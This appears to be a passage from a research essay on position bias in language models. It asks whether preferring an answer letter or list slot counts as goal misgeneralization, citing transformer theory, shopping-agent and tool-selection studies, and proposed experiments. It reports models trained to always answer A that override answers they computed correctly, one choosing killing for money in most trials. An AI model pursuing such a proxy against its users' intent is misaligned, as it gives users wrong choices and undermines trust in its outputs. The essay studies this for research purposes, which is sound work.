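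### Why the architecture favours the ends

Causal masking, the rule that information flows only forwards through the text, favours early tokens. Take a text of three tokens and heads that spread their attention evenly over everything they can see. After one layer, the last token's vector contains one third of each token. In the second layer, the vectors it draws on are themselves mixtures. The second token's vector, for example, is already half made up of the first token. The first token's share of the last vector is now

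$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{11}{18}\approx 61\%$$

while the second and third tokens have 28% and 11%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this result. With attention alone, and with limits on the size of the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

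A real network also keeps part of each token's old vector through the residual stream. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, represents a layer as

$$N=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha M$$

where $M$ is the even attention just described, $I$ leaves every vector unchanged and $\alpha$ is the weight on attention. The last row of $N^H$ gives each token's share after $H$ layers. With two layers and $\alpha=1/2$, the three tokens have shares of 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle one now has the least influence.

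Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final output of a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. The first and last tokens had the most effect, so a transformer can give some positions more influence even before training. This is a major difference from CoinRun, where the agent learned to go right from levels in which doing so earned the reward.

However, this doesn't fully explain the U-shape in the document tests. In Chowdhury's theory, only the final token has the advantage at the end, and in a typical prompt that token is in the cue for the answer, after the last document. Training would have to extend the advantage to earlier tokens, and Chowdhury reports signs that it does. Chowdhury also doesn't claim that influence on the output measures how well a model retrieves information.

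Other theories are less definite about the architecture's role. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines causal masking, the residual stream and position encoding, and predicts profiles that are often but not always U-shaped. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of input tokens than those of two simpler versions. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that neither causal masking nor the residual stream alone forces a U-shape. In the three-token example, masking alone likewise gave no U-shape, as the shares fell steadily from the first token to the last.

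Relative position encoding, which tells the network how far apart two tokens are, can favour recent text. In one version, a token's attention weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for each additional token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that after $t$ layers the influence of a token $x$ places back is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-xm}$$

The first factor counts the routes by which information can reach the current token through intermediate tokens, and the second is the penalty for distance. Influence peaks at about $x^*=t/(e^m-1)$. With 24 layers, the peak is 37 tokens back if $m$ is 0.5 and 468 tokens back if $m$ is 0.05. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, while a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

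Trained models also have attention sinks, which *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes as a few tokens at the start that receive disproportionate attention. Wu and colleagues' theory helps explain where sinks appear. If each token can attend only to a limited window of recent text, the sink still forms at the first token of the whole text, not at the start of each window. That first token can still influence every later one through the tokens in between. But a sink is weak evidence that a model favours the first document or option, because the first token is often a start marker or part of an instruction.

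### What training adds

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the item in a list of eight that matched a query. Even when the right item appeared equally often in every position, so that position didn't predict the answer, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. A U-shape appeared only when the right item was more often first or last in the training data and the network had position encoding. This seems to conflict with the U-shape in Chowdhury's untrained network, but the small networks had no residual stream, and Wu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than influence.

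A fact's position in a training document can matter as well. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on new documents and then asked about them without showing the text. The models had trouble recalling facts from the middle or end of a document. Saito and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to produce each sentence from the ones before it, which a question doesn't supply. Randomly replacing some of the input words during training made recall better and more even across positions. The poor recall is a failure to retrieve what the model has stored, and it can happen without a preference for any position.

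*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) offers evidence that more training can reduce the loss of information in the middle of a long text. Training could not help much if the architecture made the middle unreadable. The researchers suspected that ordinary training does too little to make models treat every position as important. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with questions that depended on short segments inside them, and report that this greatly reduced the loss. The result resembles what happened when researchers spread the coins out in CoinRun, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned to read the middle better or had stopped favouring the ends. Repeating the test with neutral prose before and after the training could distinguish these explanations.

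## Does a preference for a position count as a goal?

A model that has learned to answer A and a model that overlooks the tenth of twenty documents both lose accuracy when the right answer moves. If either tendency is a goal, it should persist when the content clearly points to another position, carry over to new tasks, and make use of the model's abilities. If it is only a default, the model should drop it once the content is clear. If it comes from a failure to read, it should disappear when the text becomes easier to read.

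### Three explanations

Mishra and colleagues count the preference for A as a goal in the models they trained with every right answer at A. They describe this training as a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization, in which the resulting policy "pursues answer position". They have good grounds for this view, since every reward in training was correct and several models still worked out the right number before they answered A. In some models the preference also carried over to other subjects, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it extended to the choice between honest work and killing people for money.

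On the default view, a model favours some positions, but this decides its answer only when the content makes the options about equally good. The best evidence for this comes from models that choose between tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a program built on a language model connect to outside tools, such as one that sends emails. The model picks a tool based on its name, description and list of input fields. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, requests that either of two tools could fulfil. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, the models picked the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials.

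That is about as strong as the preference in the most affected always-A models, but the preference disappeared when the request made one tool necessary. In another test, only one of two email tools had a CC field. The models picked the first-listed tool 81% to 100% of the time when the request didn't mention copying anyone. When it did, all five models picked the tool with the CC field in every valid trial, even when that tool was listed second.

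When the researchers also renamed that tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id", three models picked the tool in only 53% to 67% of the trials that asked for a copy. The new name suggests an identifier instead of an email address, so the content now gave reasons both for and against picking the tool.

On the reading view, the network extracts too little from the options for their content to affect its choice, so a bias that would otherwise be negligible decides the answer. This probably explains GPT-2's preference for A. The view also fits Qwen2.5-7B's trouble with maths problems in the middle of neutral prose.

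All three explanations fit the additive score from the multiple-choice tests. Let $d$ be the right option's lead based on content, and $b$ the bonus a wrong option gets from being in the favoured position. The model picks the wrong option whenever $b > d$. On the goal view $b$ is very large, on the reading view $d$ is close to zero, and on the default view both are moderate. A tester can learn only which of the two is larger from a single set of questions. To distinguish the explanations, the tester has to make the content more decisive and see whether the preference persists.

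When asked for a copy, those five models followed the request over their preferred position, so their preference was only a default. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to choose between honest work and killing, and it followed position over content 84% of the time. That result is compatible with both the goal view and the reading view. The model's correct arithmetic favours the goal view, because a model that writes out the right number has evidently read the question. But it may not have read the options, since it could work out that the answer is 2 without checking which letter is beside the 2.

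### What the definitions require

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it meets two conditions. It gets low reward at test time, and its behaviour $\tau$ is on average more probable for an agent pursuing a goal than for a device, which optimizes nothing ($p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$).

They also suggest two prerequisites for an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended objective. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust capabilities, and the proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it in the test. Meeting both does not guarantee that the agent learns the proxy.

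Shah and colleagues instead require that the model could do the intended task after tuning that is quick compared with teaching the task from scratch. The model must also behave consistently with a different goal, meaning that it already does the task corresponding to that goal well without any tuning.

Shah and colleagues require their own examples to meet three further conditions. The model must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, it must clearly remain capable there, and it must score close to the optimum on some non-trivial task.

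The comparison between agents and devices gives a curious result when the whole trajectory is one letter. Suppose there are four possible goals, one for each letter, and four devices that each output one letter whatever the question. Give every goal and every device a prior weight of 1/4. If a model answers A a hundred times, then

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{4} = p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The goal and device explanations score equally well however many questions the model answers, but the definition requires the goal explanation to score higher. It does for a mouse on its way to a corner, because the mouse makes different moves from different squares. One goal predicts all of those moves, whereas a device explanation has to specify the move for each square separately.

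The table applies both definitions to five cases. "Agent-device" stands for the definition that compares the two probabilities, and "capability" stands for the one based on what the model could do with a little tuning.

| Case | Did training reward the position? | Can the model do the intended task? | Does it do another task nearly perfectly? | Agent-device | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
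| Untrained letter preference | Unknown; perhaps through a slight imbalance | Usually, in larger models | Rarely; most show it only when the content is weak | Not met | Not met |
| Always-A training | Yes, on every question | Yes, where the reasoning still reaches the right number | Yes, answering A up to 99% of the time | Score is low, but goal and device tie | Met, if answering A counts as a non-trivial task |
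| Judge order effects | Unknown | Yes, when one response is clearly better | Only extreme judges, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, come near | Unclear; close pairs may have no right verdict | Not met by most judges |
| Mid-context loss | Not necessarily; the architecture can favour the ends | Often, when the problem stands at the end | No; wrong answers rarely come from one place | Not met | Not met |
| Last-number copying | Probably, since solutions usually end with their answer | Yes, the models had solved the same problems | Yes, two small models copied a wrong number 87% to 95% of the time | Unclear | Probably met |

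Whether always-A training counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the word "non-trivial", which Shah and colleagues do not define. Outputting A is easier than any task in their examples. Copying the announced answer at least requires a model to find it in the text, and the number changes from problem to problem. By this definition, small models that copy the last number are a better case of goal misgeneralization than most biased judges are, although nobody trained them to do it on purpose. The weakness of this case is that nobody has tested where the copying comes from.

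A judge model's preference for a position may not be goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals. If the people who rated responses for the judge's training tended to favour whichever came second, the feedback was wrong, and Shah and colleagues would class the result as a badly specified objective. They have the same doubt about one of their own examples, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred such answers.

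A preference can count as a goal without being total. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, though less single-mindedly than an agent that always preferred shields would have. They place its goal in the middle of a spectrum. A language model's moderate preference for the first option could therefore still count as a goal. But the agent gave up apples to collect shields, whereas a model needs no more effort to answer with one letter than with another.

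### How far does the comparison with game agents hold?

A CoinRun agent has to cross a whole level to reach the right-hand end, while a language model gives its answer letter in one step. The agent also uses its skill at dodging monsters to get there, so its capabilities serve the proxy. In the juice-box example, by contrast, the arithmetic contributed nothing to the answer A, and the model would have given the same letter if it had added the prices wrongly.

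Written reasoning has many steps, and a model could use them to build a case for A. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested often did this when the answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. In that respect, a pattern in the prompt produced more goal-like behaviour than three stages of training with reward did in Qwen2.5-3B.

A slot also differs from a point on a map because it exists only in relation to a list in the prompt, but this matters less than it might seem, since an agent's proxy goal can lack a fixed location too. One agent described by Shah and colleagues had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than it would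 have by moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. Its proxy was wherever the partner went next.

A proxy can be something other than a place. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where the red line didn't block the way, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Like the partner bot, the gem is something the agent has to find. A model that favours the last option likewise has to find the end of the list. A model that outputs A whatever the prompt contains has nothing to find, so it is less like these agents than a model with a true slot preference.

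The two kinds of network also differ in what they represent. Trinh and colleagues write that the CoinRun agent's internal features don't seem to capture the coin. They attribute this to a training algorithm that neglects anything not immediately relevant to reward. Some always-A models, by contrast, compute the right answer and then override it, probably because they could already do arithmetic before the training that led them to always answer A.

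This difference does not count against the goal view, because the maze network also represents the cheese and still sometimes sends the mouse to the corner. If anything, a language model that has the right answer but overrides it strengthens the case under the capability definition, because it shows directly that the model could have done the intended task. For the CoinRun agent, researchers had to infer that ability from how easily other agents learned to fetch coins.

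### Do shopping and tool-using agents work to reach a position?

Agents that act over several steps could provide better evidence, because a position can then take effort to reach. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent takes a screenshot, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the basket. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, randomizing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then estimated how many logits each feature added to a product's score.

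Placing a product in the top row added 1.22 logits for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the columns, GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. With eight identical products, Claude would choose the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time.

These effects are large, but modest differences in content can cancel them. By the same estimates, an extra quarter of a star in a product's rating offsets being in the lower row with Claude, and an extra eighth of a star is enough with GPT-4.1.

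Position effects persisted when the agents received a ranked text list instead of a screenshot, and telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effects. This resistance somewhat resembles a goal, but a default might also persist, because the instruction gives a model no new reason to choose between two similar products. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced the preview version with the official release.

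Allouah and colleagues avoided deep navigation to isolate the choice itself, so no product was harder to reach than another. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) made the product in the favoured position more expensive rather than harder to reach. They offered models two otherwise identical products and found the price premium at which a model stopped favouring the first-listed one.

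At equal prices, every model almost always chose the first product. Models that respond to price stopped choosing it at a premium of 3.2% or less, and GPT-4o mini stopped at 14.0%. Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B still chose it at premiums above 80%. The premium a model accepts is roughly its bonus for position divided by its sensitivity to price. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B barely react to price, so their high premiums could come from a small bonus for position rather than a strong preference for it.

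In the mock shop, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The contrast with 3.2% may be partly due to the different models. It may also arise because identical products differ only in price, whereas price in the shop competed with ratings, reviews and brands. Either way, these agents do not seem to assign a position a stable value that they trade off against money.

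The direction of the preference is no more stable. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a small model favoured the first of two identically described tools by 72 percentage points. When the researchers praised a tool whose stated limit was too small for the request, the same model favoured the second position by 71 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the last of four options when Ovcharov hid the examination question. In the tool study by Li and colleagues, however, it always picked the first of two order-placing tools with different names. These reversals are easier to explain as a default that depends on the format than as a goal of reaching the first or last place.

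The choices in the mock shop and the tool study took a single step. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) let agents browse product pages over several steps, but most decided quickly instead of gathering more information, for example by scrolling. Such an agent could favour the top of a page merely because it never saw the bottom, which is nearly the reverse of what the CoinRun agent does. In none of the results above did the favoured position take more steps to reach than the alternatives, so they don't show an agent working to reach one.

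### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Suppose a tester trains a model on four-option questions whose right answer is always last, then gives it six options with the right answer somewhere else. A model that has learned to output D or choose the fourth option will answer D, while one that has learned to choose the last option will answer F, which was never rewarded in training. The closest test reported so far is the comparison of four and five options by Jeong and colleagues, but their models had no such training.

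Lists of different lengths would also help distinguish goals from devices. Suppose the model answers D, E and F on lists of four, five and six options. There are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 devices that assign one letter to each length, so if all are equally likely, these answers have a probability of 1/120. If "reach the last option" is one of four equally likely goals, they have a probability of 1/4, which favours the goal by 30 to 1. However, this ratio depends heavily on which devices the tester allows. "Output the label of the last option" is also a simple device, and including it would shrink the advantage or even remove it. The answer F would therefore show that the model follows the end of the list, but it would be only modest evidence of a goal.

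Shuffling the labels during training would separate the letter from the slot. For one group of models, the right answer would always be in the first slot, with a random letter beside it. For a second group, the right answer would always be labeled A but appear in a random slot. The first group could not earn the reward just by outputting A, so those models would have to find the first option and read its letter. If the first group learned much more slowly than the second, the models that Mishra and colleagues trained probably learned the letter rather than the slot.

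The same models could help to test the reading view. After a model calculates that the juice boxes differ by 2 dollars but answers A, the tester could ask which letter is beside the 2. If the model answers D, it can read the options and chose A anyway. If it can't identify the letter, it has trouble reading the options or matching numbers to letters, and its preference for A may be only a default when that step fails.

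A third experiment would require the agent to scroll to reach the favoured position. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) describes a suitable setting, in which an agent sees 1,200 pixels of a web page at a time and moves 600 pixels with each scroll, so the bottom of a 3,000-pixel page is three scrolls away. A tester could train an agent on pages where the rewarded product is always at the bottom, then test it on pages where the only product that meets the request is at the top. An agent with a location proxy would scroll past that product, as the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, while an agent with only a default would take it.

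An agent might also scroll down just to compare products. A second agent, trained with the rewarded product in random places, would show how much scrolling to expect from comparison alone. Rotating the products through all the places, as *BiasBusters* (2025) did with sets of five interchangeable tools, would keep a preference for one product from being mistaken for a preference for its place.

The tester could then penalize each scroll by $c$. If reaching the bottom is worth $w$ to the agent, it should be willing to scroll up to $w/c$ times. The number of scrolls it makes before giving up would measure the preference in effort, much as Buecheler and colleagues measured it in money. In a precedent from the game agents, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening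 the last chest, even though half of them were useless and the detour lowered its time-discounted reward.

If the web agent also gave something up to reach the bottom of the page, this would show that training can give a language model a location proxy, but not that ordinary preferences for a letter or a slot are of the same kind. To find out whether they are, the tester would have to give the same pages to models without the special training. If those models decide as quickly as the agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, most of them will probably not scroll to the bottom.
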